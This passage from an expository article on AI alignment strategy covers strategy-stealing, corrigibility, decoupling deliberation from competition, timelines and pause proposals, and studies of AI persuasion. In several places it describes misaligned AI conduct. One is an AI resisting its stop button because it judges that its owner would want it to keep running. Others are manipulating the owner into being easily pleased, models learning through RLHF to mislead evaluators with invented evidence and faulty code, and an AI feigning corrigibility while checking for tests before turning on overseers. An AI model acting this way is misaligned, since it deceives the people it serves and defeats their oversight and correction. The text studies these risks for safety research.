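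Keeping that influence flexible puts her AI at a disadvantage. An AI that only wants to build warehouses can spend its money on them as it goes along, while hers has to hold things it can later exchange for something else. The disadvantage may be small at first, since money, land and computers are useful for almost any goal.

Christiano supports the idea with a theorem from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and the rules divide a fixed total among the players. The theorem applies to symmetric games, where two players who swap actions also swap shares. Suppose there are 100 equally powerful groups of AIs and only one is unaligned.

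1. The 99 aligned groups find out what strategy the unaligned group is using.
2. Each of them follows that strategy independently.
3. Since the rules treat all 100 groups alike, each has the same expected share.
4. The shares add up to 1, so each group expects 1/100, and the aligned groups together expect 99/100.

The aligned groups don't need to know why the strategy works. They could be completely wrong about which resources will matter in a century and still expect 99% of the total.

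The guarantee is weaker when the unaligned group is larger. If it has 40% of the players, the aligned 60% can form only one group of the same size, with 20% left over, so the theorem guarantees them only half. A reader pointed out that this can't be improved in general, because in some games a coalition of nearly two thirds can't get more than half. Taylor describes games in which a majority can take almost everything, so an aligned minority has no guarantee.

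The 99% figure is an average, so in a winner-take-all contest it means a 1% chance of losing everything. Taylor also warns that real strategies depend on circumstances. If a competitor grew rich by buying the land around its own port, the AI's owner can't buy the same land. The AI would have to work out the general method behind the purchase and apply it to its owner's situation, and Taylor says it isn't obvious how to do that.

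### Where copying fails

Christiano himself discusses eleven objections. He says he made the assumption for the sake of argument, and he accepted Wei Dai's point that making it true is a separate research goal that still needs a better name.

Part of the difficulty is that people are easier to hurt than AIs. An unaligned AI could cause a pandemic or a food shortage, or threaten to, and people couldn't retaliate in kind. It can also follow a single plan, while the people it competes with argue among themselves and keep to laws and customs that it ignores. Taylor's 99 groups each carry out their strategy perfectly, which 99% of humanity would struggle to do.

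An AI that waits for human approval, or avoids methods its overseer can't check, will usually gain resources more slowly than one that does neither. Even a small difference in growth rates can erase a large head start if it lasts. For example, if aligned AIs start with 99% of all resources and increase them by 50% a year, while unaligned AIs start with 1% and double theirs every year, the two groups will have equal resources after about 16 years.

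People may also give their share away. Christiano is particularly concerned that some will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. Others will spend on the present what an unaligned AI would save for the future. He thinks this spending gives unaligned AIs a one-time advantage but doesn't otherwise change the competition. Dai called that too glib, since people could lose much of the future's potential value even from a one-time loss.

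One critic examined problems like these and concluded that the assumption is more or less totally false. That seems right about the world today. The assumption can still be useful as a standard for AI developers, because each failure points to an advantage that they would have to take away from unaligned AIs or give to aligned ones.

### Can short-term wishes guide long-term competition?

Dai's main objection is that a corrigible AI, which respects its user's short-term wishes, can't also win a long contest. People don't recognise every resource that will matter. A reputation, a strategic location or a technology that takes years to develop may look worthless to the user until it is too late to acquire it. An AI that defers to her would repeat her mistakes, and unaligned AIs would take advantage of them. Dai compares this to playing chess against a superhuman opponent. He can see that the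 opponent is getting better positions, but he can only respond by letting his own AI choose every move.

Christiano replied that by a short-term preference he means something like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", not an instruction like "start a car company". The owner can ask for flexible influence without knowing which resources to collect.

Dai found this much broader than Christiano's earlier examples, such as an AI learning that someone wants an appointment on Tuesday. He suspected that the term was vague enough to mean narrow wishes when Christiano argued that the AI was safe, and broad ones when Christiano argued that it was competitive. Christiano replied that he meant the narrow methods only for one step in iterated amplification. The AI that people use would learn from an even smarter overseer, whose view of what resources are worth would reflect everything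 the unaligned AIs know.

He added that he was talking about preferences *on reflection*, roughly what the owner would want if she understood the situation. She can't tell by herself whether she is in control of her company, so an AI can't serve her wish to stay in control by going along with her current impression. Another reader, riceissa, then listed six ways a preference might be "short" or "long". Christiano said he meant only two of them: the preference concerns the near future, and the AI judges its next action instead of pursuing some open-ended goal. The preference can still be based on a lot of reflection.

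This makes the proposal more consistent, but Dai pointed out that an AI might then decide that its owner would, on reflection, want it to keep running, and resist when she presses the stop button. Christiano thinks an AI that understands people well and is well calibrated should be right on average when it decides not to be corrigible, but the owner wants a stop button mainly for when the AI is wrong.

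The reply also requires an overseer that knows as much about resources as any unaligned AI does, which is close to full universality. A local overseer could still order an AI to acquire flexible influence, but it couldn't tell whether the AI was doing this well or for whose benefit.

### Letting AIs compete while people think

In 2021 Christiano described the larger aim as *decoupling* deliberation from competition. Deliberation is how people learn about the world, work out what they want and settle their disagreements. Competition includes making money, campaigning for office and fighting wars. He fears that competition will speed up as AIs take part in it, and that people will end up with whatever values and AIs are best at winning.

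The owner and her main rival could respond by agreeing to stop competing until both know what they want. Christiano thought this would be very hard, because a real pause would have to stop fighting and any economic development that could give one side an advantage later. He didn't dismiss the idea, but he thought people would probably need a stopgap.

Under decoupling, the two companies keep competing through their AIs while each owner stays out of it and thinks at her own pace. When she knows what she wants, she tells her AI how to use what it has gathered. People already do this to a limited extent when they earn money first and decide later what to do with it, but twenty years of earning money changes a person. Once AIs do nearly all the work, the owner's own contribution hardly matters, so she can spend those twenty years thinking.

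Decoupling needs aligned AI. If her best way to compete is to build AIs that care about winning, they will eventually compete with her.

Even with aligned AI, deliberation would not be fully separate from competition, partly because people use persuasion for both. Bargaining is another problem. Suppose the owner and her rival don't know who will come out ahead, and both would promise today that the winner will treat the loser decently. If they need five years to agree on terms and their AIs settle the contest in two, the winner no longer has much reason to promise anything. Christiano suggests they could quickly make a minimal agreement, for instance not to look at the results until they have negotiated a better agreement. He calls such ideas pretty weird and says he has no real answer to the problem.

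He also worries about what happens when decoupling works. Competition now takes resources away from people who refuse to think about what they want, communities that keep making errors, and people so careless that they would eventually build a misaligned AI. With full decoupling, they would keep their share however badly they deliberated. For example, a business owner who misunderstands her market today loses money and may notice why, but if her AI makes money for her regardless, she can stay wrong for decades.

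Christiano doesn't think competition is a reliable safeguard, and on balance he still favours decoupling. He would like to keep some of the discipline that competition imposes, for example by having states compete to be good places to live instead of fighting wars. He also thinks a careful person would look for choices that would make her lose in open competition and ask whether she really endorses them. This check helps only people who are already careful.

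### Counting the months

Decoupling can't work if AIs become more capable faster than anyone can keep them aligned. Greenblatt's essay offers a way to account for the time that keeping AIs aligned takes. He considers a stage when people let AIs do almost all the work of building more capable successors, dealing with outside dangers and choosing a strategy. People would keep control of long-run questions, such as how to govern the Earth.

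Each new level of capability requires extra work to keep the AIs well-intentioned and competent at tasks that are hard to check. Greenblatt's *deference-goodness tax* is the ratio of this work to the research needed to reach that level. If reaching a level takes two months of research and the extra safety work takes one, the tax is 50%. It could be negligible if researchers have already found methods that keep working as AIs improve, or it could be 1,000%. He expects it to become small eventually, because safety work benefits more from extra thinking than from extra computing power, and AIs will make thinking plentiful.

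In practice, the tax uses up a developer's lead, which is the time it has before an outside danger becomes a catastrophe. The developer doesn't need enough lead at the start to cover the whole tax, because its AIs can gain more time along the way by negotiating with foreign rivals or sabotaging them, arguing for new policies, or giving other developers better safety methods.

Greenblatt states this in words. The formula below is not his, but a simplified version of his account written for this reference. Let L be the starting lead in months, n the months of safety work needed at each level, and b the months that AIs at that level then buy. For every level k:

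L + (b₁ + … + bₖ₋₁) ≥ n₁ + … + nₖ

The starting lead plus the time bought so far must cover the time needed so far. Suppose three levels need 1, 2 and 3 months of safety work, and the AIs buy 1.5 months after the first level and 3 after the second.

| Level | Months needed so far | Months available with a lead of 2 | Months available with a lead of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
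| 3 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

The smallest lead that works is 1.5 months, so a lead of two months is enough. With a lead of one month, the developer is half a month short at the second level and must either skip some of the safety work or leave itself exposed to the outside danger.

A developer needs enough time at each stage, not just in total. If the second-level AIs could buy 4 months instead of 3, a developer with a one-month lead would have 6.5 months in all and need only 6. It would still fail, because it would run out of time before the extra month arrived. Small errors in the estimates also matter. If the second level requires 3 months of safety work instead of 2, the smallest sufficient lead rises from 1.5 months to 2.5.

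Greenblatt tentatively puts the chance of success above 90% with a small or moderate lead, such as one month, if the first AIs that people defer to are good enough to improve their successors. This figure leaves out much of the risk, because he mostly assumes that those AIs aren't scheming and that tests of them aren't misleading. He also expects that nobody will know in advance how much lead is needed. He accepts that outside dangers may sometimes be serious enough to justify going beyond the level at which people can be confident that the AI is aligned. A developer could use that reasoning to press ahead if its lead were half a month too short, or if it had merely convinced itself that its lead was too short.

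All these months go towards keeping AIs safe. People's deliberation would take much longer to overtake the AI, if it ever did. So the AIs would have to use a lead of a few months to make the world stable enough for people to deliberate for years or decades.

### How much time there may be

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects very little time before AI overtakes human researchers. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that all of the group's forecasters think a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This means a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. The forecasters give a 35–65% chance that AIs able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

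Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a large effect by November was below 4%.

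They then estimated the arrival date by several methods. Their full model, restricted to scenarios that match METR's figure, gives a median of February 2027. Extending the recent trend in AIs' research judgement gives July or September 2027. Extending staff reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The earliest date would leave about three months from the date of the forecast, and the latest about a year and a half.

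Such forecasts change a lot. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director, had brought forward his median date, from late 2029 to mid-2028, for AI that companies would value above all their human software engineers. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or would fail if AI took longer.

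The evidence from METR is hard for outsiders to check. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data because it might help competitors. One sceptic said the report was missing too much. Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate badly needs more and better evidence.

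Christiano's estimates are similar. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he said that if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly even. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) that Christiano also gave perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if there is no slowdown.

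He also worries that developers can't protect whatever lead they have. If a company holds back a dangerous model and someone steals it, the thief catches up at once. In the three-level example, a developer that starts two months ahead has one month of that lead left after the first level, plus the 1.5 months its AIs have bought. If a theft wipes out the remaining lead, the developer has only 1.5 months for work that takes 2. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself.

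### Slowing down together

A company that stops for a month to deliberate loses a month of its lead unless its rivals stop too, so most current proposals are for coordinated pauses.

In June 2026, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI. Channels TV's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development* (2026) reports that, according to the company, a real pause would require several companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify. Anthropic compared this to nuclear arms control but expected it to be harder, since training an AI is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

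In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The statement didn't ask for a pause, and the signatories disagreed about what should follow. One of them, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but prefers a planned approach to a panicked one, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

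In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes a plan from Amodei that starts with independent safety reviewers inside companies, then moves to common standards among democracies, and ends with global agreements. The plan also includes strict limits on AI chip exports. President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. China also rejected Amodei's call, according to a Rest of World report listed in Shapira's notes to *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*.

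By early December, these proposals had not produced a binding agreement to slow down. Christiano still wants developers to start slowing down now. This is a considerable change from 2021, when he hoped decoupling would be enough until a pause became possible. Decoupling relies on AIs that people can trust to compete for them, and he now says that none of the available fixes for AIs that cheat and deceive is reliable yet. He wants to use the extra time to improve security and governance, so that developers are able to stop later, when their models are more dangerous and more worth stealing.

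Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the security company Gladstone AI, doubt that a treaty will come in time. In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris calls a treaty a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it. The brothers expect Trump and Xi to negotiate directly after an AI accident that kills many people. The United States would then need to verify that China had stopped, and Jeremie Harris says the technology to do that with confidence doesn't exist yet.

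## How the deliberation itself can be corrupted

Suppose a pause or a competitive AI gives the owner the ten years she needs. She could spend them safe, fed and free to read whatever she likes, and still reach conclusions she would have rejected had she known what led her to them. Christiano and colleagues give an ordinary example, in which someone clever talks her into a position she doesn't really endorse, and an exotic one, in which a virus slowly changes her values while causing few symptoms. She wouldn't notice either when checking on tomorrow's version of herself.

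She can't rely on narrow elicitation to expose either one. With a more ambitious method, she might learn whether anything she would disapprove of had influenced her, but the three researchers doubt their approaches could achieve this. They would rather not depend on the AI for warnings at all. Their alternative relies on manipulation being rare, because it happens only when someone chooses their actions very carefully.

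### The ten-second advertisement

In their example, a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips in the world as possible shows someone a ten-second advertisement. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are great and devotes her time to making them. If an AI judges its actions by what she concludes after deliberating, the advertisement did no harm and the AI should help her make paperclips. She sees nothing wrong when she looks back, so she would never reward the AI for warning her about the advertisement.

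Before she watched this advertisement, she could have seen many others instead, and she had no strong preference between them. Christiano and colleagues would have the AI consider all the people she might have become. Almost all of them think a world devoted to paperclips is pretty bad, and the only one who disagrees is the real her, who happened to see this advertisement.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible advertisements, and the futures they lead to look equally good to the owner beforehand. In 999 of those futures, she later gives a paperclip world 5 points out of 100 and an ordinary prosperous world 80. In the remaining one, she gives them 100 and 10. An AI that consults only that version of her will make paperclips. If it averages over all 1,000, the paperclip world scores about 5.1 and the ordinary world 79.9, so the one unusual advertisement has almost no effect, even if nobody understands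 how it persuades her or recognizes it as manipulative.

The AI has to consider different actions by the marketer as well as its own. If the marketer would show the same advertisement whatever the AI did, every future the AI was choosing between would include that advertisement. So the AI has to answer questions such as "What would she have thought if the marketer had chosen differently?" Christiano and colleagues think answering such questions may remain an open problem even if someone solves narrow elicitation. An AI that can't identify any particular trick might still suspect that someone is being manipulative. The researchers hope the same abstract reasoning would let it estimate what would have happened if the manipulator had acted differently.

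The method has drawbacks even if the AI can answer. In one future out of 1,000, the owner might come across a sound argument that changes her mind about how to treat animals, and averaging would discount her opinion just as it discounts the paperclip enthusiast's. Averaging also fails if manipulation is common. If 600 of the 1,000 advertisements had the same effect, the paperclip world would win by 62 points to 38.

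### Keeping the judge out of the world she judges

The owner's own AI may also have a reason to manipulate her. Its job is to gather flexible influence for her, and it judges its success by how pleased people are later. Making money in a competitive economy is hard, and turning her into someone who is happy with whatever she gets might be much easier.

Christiano and colleagues therefore want someone who doesn't live in a future to evaluate it. Suppose plan A doubles the value of the company, while plan B halves it and makes the owner easy to please. If each version of her scores her own future, she might give A 80 points and B 95, and the AI would choose B. If the version from A judges B instead, she learns that the company has shrunk and gives B 20 points. Making the people in B more contented no longer improves B's score.

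The judge learns about the other future by questioning today's AI, so this safeguard still needs honest answers. It also doesn't protect the judge from manipulation in her own future, which is a reason to combine it with averaging. And the judge may not want the same things as the people she is judging. For example, a version of the owner who never had children might undervalue a future in which she has three. Christiano and colleagues think the basic idea can probably work despite such problems.

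### When the normal case is the odd one out

They also describe a case in which averaging gives the wrong answer. Suppose people can think properly only in the kind of air they are adapted to. In a slightly different atmosphere they feel fine, but over many years they go mad, so gradually that an outside observer can't tell that anything has gone wrong.

Suppose an AI compares how people deliberate in 1,000 different atmospheres, and they go mad in 990 of them. Averaging the results would treat madness as the proper result of deliberation, because the method can't distinguish a rare condition that human reasoning needs, such as the right atmosphere, from a rare trick that corrupts it.

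The three researchers propose presuming that the average is right unless there is a good argument against it. One such argument is that a situation closely resembles the conditions people are adapted to. The AI could keep people in familiar conditions where possible, without needing to know why the atmosphere matters. It could also isolate them from some changes, or agree with other AIs to change things slowly. The researchers reject the simpler rule of trusting whatever would happen if nobody interfered, because the default may already include sophisticated manipulators.

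They expect this problem to be easier than manipulation because nobody is designing the atmosphere to defeat the AI, and they regard it as a general difficulty of rapid technological change. But a rule of favouring familiar conditions suits air better than ideas. An AI following it might have kept the printing press out of a medieval town, and it's hard to say which of today's new influences are harmful, like the bad air, and which are beneficial, like the press.

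### Can a defender recognise manipulation?

The safeguards work best if the owner's AI understands manipulation about as well as the manipulator does. Wei Dai challenged Christiano with the case of an attacker who tells his AI to talk to Christiano in the attacker's name, perhaps for years. The AI tries to convince Christiano of some moral theory and get him to spread it to his friends, without triggering his filters. Dai asked how any filter could distinguish this from a normal conversation about ethics.

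Christiano answered that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as creating one. If the attacker's AI writes many messages and sends the one it expects to work best, an equally capable defender will expect the same effect. Suppose the defender is estimating what Christiano would conclude after ideal reflection, and knows everything the attacker knows. Then no message can push its estimate in a direction the attacker could have predicted. If a message would predictably sway Christiano, the defender will give less weight to what he says after reading it.

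A subtler attacker might think of several remarks that an honest person could make, then choose the one that best serves his purpose. Suppose honest remarks move the owner's opinion about selling her company by random amounts that average zero, with a standard deviation of one unit. If the attacker always picks the best of ten, each remark moves her about 1.5 units towards selling. After 100 remarks, he would have moved her about 154 units towards selling, while honest conversation would typically have moved her about 10 units either way. An AI that could measure these effects would have good reason to suspect him after only four remarks, because honest conversation would produce a shift that large only about once in a thousand times.

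But this assumes the AI knows that honest remarks don't push the owner either way on average. If selling is the right decision, honest advisers will also keep pushing her towards it. The AI sees only the remark that arrives, not the nine the attacker discarded. Christiano thought this difficulty arises mainly when the right conclusion depends on something other people know but the owner and her AI don't, or when the AI has to defer to other people for safety reasons.

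Dai had in mind a false philosophical claim whose error neither Christiano nor his AI could find. He thinks detecting such errors requires knowing which kinds of philosophical reasoning reliably lead to the truth. If two AIs are equally capable but neither has this knowledge, the defender may know exactly how an argument will affect the owner without knowing whether it *should* affect her. Christiano's reply is convincing for false statements and threats, but it doesn't solve this case.

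Dai also imagined a filter that learns what he would naturally say and treats anything unusual as a sign that someone has compromised him. But honest people also say unusual things when they change their minds. His own AI might warn him that Christiano's filter would flag a new idea, and he might decide not to mention it. Moral progress would then depend on which ideas the filters classed as normal. If the filters were badly designed, people might never be able to fix them together, because a sincere proposal to change a filter would look like an attack on it.

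Christiano would rather examine a message's effects than guess whether its sender is malicious. He also hopes people will put off moral deliberation during the most dangerous period of technological change and tell their AIs not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good, but he worries that people will keep arguing on the internet anyway.

### Drift without a manipulator

A community's ways of thinking can also get worse without anyone intending it. Dai suggests that beliefs partly signal something about the people who hold them, as clothes do, so standards of evidence may drift like fashions. New technology can disrupt those standards too, and his recent examples are cable news and social media. In his view, the standards of the European Enlightenment spread largely because societies adopted them to compete with others or to avoid conquest. Decoupling would remove that pressure,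 and it's unclear what else would correct later drift.

Averaging over many futures would do little against drift with a common cause, such as a technology that everyone uses.

Christiano saw little evidence that permanent decline would be widespread. He guessed that failures of deliberation would reduce the future's potential value by about 10% through mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and by another 10% through mistakes that are harder to avoid. Dai thought the loss could easily exceed 50%. Dai conceded that he had no direct evidence of permanent decline, since nobody can see the far future, but he considered the recent decline in political discussion severe and asked what would make people recover from bad ideas.

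Both sets of numbers are guesses. Christiano thought most of the first 10% would come from people locking in a mistaken view before they could correct it. For example, the owner might order her AI to ignore any future change of mind about the factory. He would therefore restrict some kinds of binding commitment that AI could make possible.

### How well AI persuades people now

AI is already better than skilled people at changing opinions in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with ordinary people, professional fundraisers and elite debaters, including four world champions. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. On British policy questions, AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the elite debaters on a 100-point scale, even though the debaters had chosen the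 topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them didn't significantly improve their results. The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up.

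In the experiments in *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and removing facts from the AI's arguments was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Asking the AI to be concise cut the number of claims by about a third without a detectable loss of persuasion, so more claims don't always make the AI more persuasive.

Facts may not give the truth an advantage in persuasion. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI argued for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. In the first, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, arguing against a theory lowered belief by 12.1 points and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. The sizes of these effects did not differ significantly. People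 rated the AI that promoted conspiracies as more informative and more collaborative than the AI that argued against them.

The truth did have some advantages. Belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of people when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. After another AI conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below its starting level. Telling a standard model to use only accurate information reduced the misleading effect from 11.9 points to 4.6, although a careful selection of mostly true claims could still mislead people. These remedies depend on someone knowing which claims are true, and the owner's questions about what she should value have no established answers to check against.

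Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, studied a subject closer to hers. Fifty-three people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later.

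The chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was high and strictness when it was low, but extreme ratings also tend to move towards the middle without any persuasion. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, and the researchers conclude from this that people didn't notice its influence, but that evidence is only indirect. The sample was also small, so the result needs a larger replication.

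Watching the owner's stated opinions may not be enough to detect influence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a conversation with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But the versions that changed attitudes most weren't reliably the ones that changed behaviour most.

### Influence that resembles deliberation

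In most of these experiments, researchers instructed the AIs to persuade. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) asked whether AI also influences people when it only discusses an issue with them, and whether that influence is good. They compared this influence with that of *deliberative polls*, in which researchers poll a random sample of citizens before and after they read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question competing experts.

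In the experiment, 4,088 people in the United States discussed topics covering 65 policy proposals with one of six AI models. The conversations lasted about ten minutes on average. Opinions tended to move in the same directions as in earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals. A control group that talked with the AI about travel showed no such pattern.

The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the deliberative polls, but didn't shrink after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but didn't test this. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how training on people's preferences can make a model agree with its users more.

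The six models also had very similar effects. This makes it less likely that a single company's model will push the public in an unusual direction, but it creates a problem for averaging over futures. If every model the owner might consult would push her in much the same direction, the average would include that push without revealing it.

Hewitt and colleagues don't want developers to use their benchmark as a training target. An AI could move opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll by completely different means, and a good argument might sometimes move people away from what a poll found.

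AI can also mediate between people. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues published a study of the Habermas Machine, a system built by Google DeepMind. One model drafts statements that a group might agree on, and another predicts how strongly each member would endorse them. Members criticise the winning draft, and the system revises it. The study involved 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and that the AI took minority criticisms into account.

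It also reports Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with letting people reason freely together. The system searches for statements people will endorse, so it could find wording that hides a disagreement as easily as it finds a real compromise. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which people were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI ran it.

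*Habermolt* (2026) observes that AI mediators still require people to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. This would save people a lot of time, but they might then receive conclusions they hadn't reached through their own reasoning.

### Training an AI to please its judge

An AI rewarded for winning people's approval can learn to mislead them without being told to. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a computer program.

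After training, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved their work more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 points on the programming task. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed simple tests and were harder to read.

There is now good reason to doubt these 2024 figures. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found major bugs in the experiments that made cheating unusually likely. On the reading task, for example, the model awarding rewards didn't see the passage that the answers were about. When they fixed one experiment and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims. The danger is still real. In an online version, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to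 Mislead Humans*, they accept that training on human feedback gives an AI an incentive to mislead people and that this has happened in real products.

People's later opinions can reveal some of this. In a study of simulated shopping, *RLHS* found that a chatbot trained on immediate ratings pleased buyers slightly more at first, but their satisfaction fell sharply once they learned what they had bought. A chatbot trained on feedback given with hindsight served them better. Hindsight works here because buyers still want the same things when the product arrives. It doesn't reveal the problem for the woman who saw the paperclip advertisement, because her values changed along with the result and she is still satisfied afterwards.

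### What short studies cannot show

The experiments cover much shorter periods than the ten years the owner might spend deliberating. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) studied manipulative conversations with 1,035 people but measured their beliefs only right afterwards. *Talk2AI* (2026) followed people through only four weeks of repeated conversations on one topic.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. This suggests that a single conversation rarely changes someone's opinion for good. It doesn't show what happens when people talk to an AI every day, and the researchers list repeated conversations as a question for future research.

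Whether the effects of repeated conversations add up could matter a great deal. Suppose an effect of 12.9 points fades by the same percentage each month until 1.9 points remain after ten months, and the owner has one such conversation every month. If each conversation adds a full 12.9 points to whatever is left from earlier ones, her opinion eventually settles about 74 points from where it would otherwise have been. If later conversations only restore what has faded, the effect never exceeds 12.9 points. We can't tell from the existing data which is closer to the truth.

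Longer studies would help, but it would be hard to find a control group for them. An experiment detects an AI's influence by comparing people who talked to it with people who didn't. Once nearly everyone has used AI for years, even those who avoid it will hear its arguments from friends, colleagues and newspapers. If a whole society's values shift together, there may be no unaffected group to compare it with.

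## Deciding when to hand off, and how much

People may never be able to measure how much AI has shaped their judgement, so the owner can't wait for proof that her deliberation is sound before she decides what to hand over. She may also hand things over without deciding to. In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025), the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer imagines someone who must approve the work of agents that complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day. That is a day's work for 5,000 people, so she would be approving it without knowing what it contains.

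*Types of handoff to AIs* distinguishes handing off trust from handing off decisions. The owner hands off trust when she gives up the ability to stop an AI that turns against her. She hands off decisions when she lets it choose for her. She could have good reason to keep making decisions herself even if she were sure that the AI would obey her and never lie. One reader pointed out that a president who makes every decision himself but relies on an AI's briefings has handed over more than he appears to.

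### A start that corrects itself

The case for handing off before an AI is perfect relies on a *basin of attraction*, a range of starting points from which errors shrink. In a passage quoted in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Christiano argues that an agent normally builds successors that share its own preferences, so if it has a distorted version of the owner's values, it will pass on that version or a worse one. But a corrigible agent wants its successors to share the *owner's* preferences, so errors that shrink within one AI should keep shrinking from one generation to the next.

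Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks an AI needs more than corrigibility, because one that wants to help could still build a dangerous successor through poor judgement. He describes a "Basin of Good Deference", in which AIs are aligned, wise and competent enough to make each generation better than the last in all three respects. They must also avoid causing a catastrophe and deal with outside dangers before their lead runs out.

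He suggests that the first such AIs should match the judgement of top human experts in safety research and sustain it through the equivalent of decades of work. Those experts disagree about a great deal, but he doesn't think this rules out a handoff. He expects the judgement of any of several thoughtful researchers to be good enough, although the worse choices might make the work perhaps five times slower. People could also fill in where the AIs were weak, for instance by choosing the strategy until a later generation of AIs could do it.

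Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but not about how it works or how hard it is to enter. Without such a basin, AIs could still do other work for people, but people could not leave them to make the next generation of AIs trustworthy.

### Systems that only seem corrigible

Yudkowsky doubts that learned corrigibility would last as an AI became more intelligent. In an exchange with Christiano, he compares deference with believing that 51 is prime. A superintelligence could in principle hold this false belief and still reason well about everything else. But most of what it learned about arithmetic would count against the belief, and people would be very unlikely to instil it by labelling examples. Yudkowsky thinks it is similarly unnatural for a mind to defer to people who reason differently. He also expects that training would leave an AI behaving strangely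 on unusual inputs, and that a powerful AI would keep producing such inputs for itself.

Another participant suspected that there is a broad basin of *seeming* corrigible until an AI can turn on its overseers, but no broad basin of being corrigible. An AI that only seemed corrigible might spend 99% of its thinking on behaving well and 1% on working out whether anyone was testing it.

Christiano replied that an AI waiting to turn on people was never in the basin. The basin stops small imperfections from growing into disasters, but overseers must separately rule out a sudden betrayal. He suggested searching for inputs that would provoke one, checking whole ranges of inputs at once, and inspecting the model's internal computation. He would also keep training the AI on the new situations it met, so he wasn't counting on its corrigibility to carry over by itself.

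Christiano thought there was more than a one in three chance that alignment is a problem whose solutions keep working as AI improves. He thought Yudkowsky was more than 90% confident that it isn't. Even Christiano's estimate is consistent with alignment probably needing constant repair.

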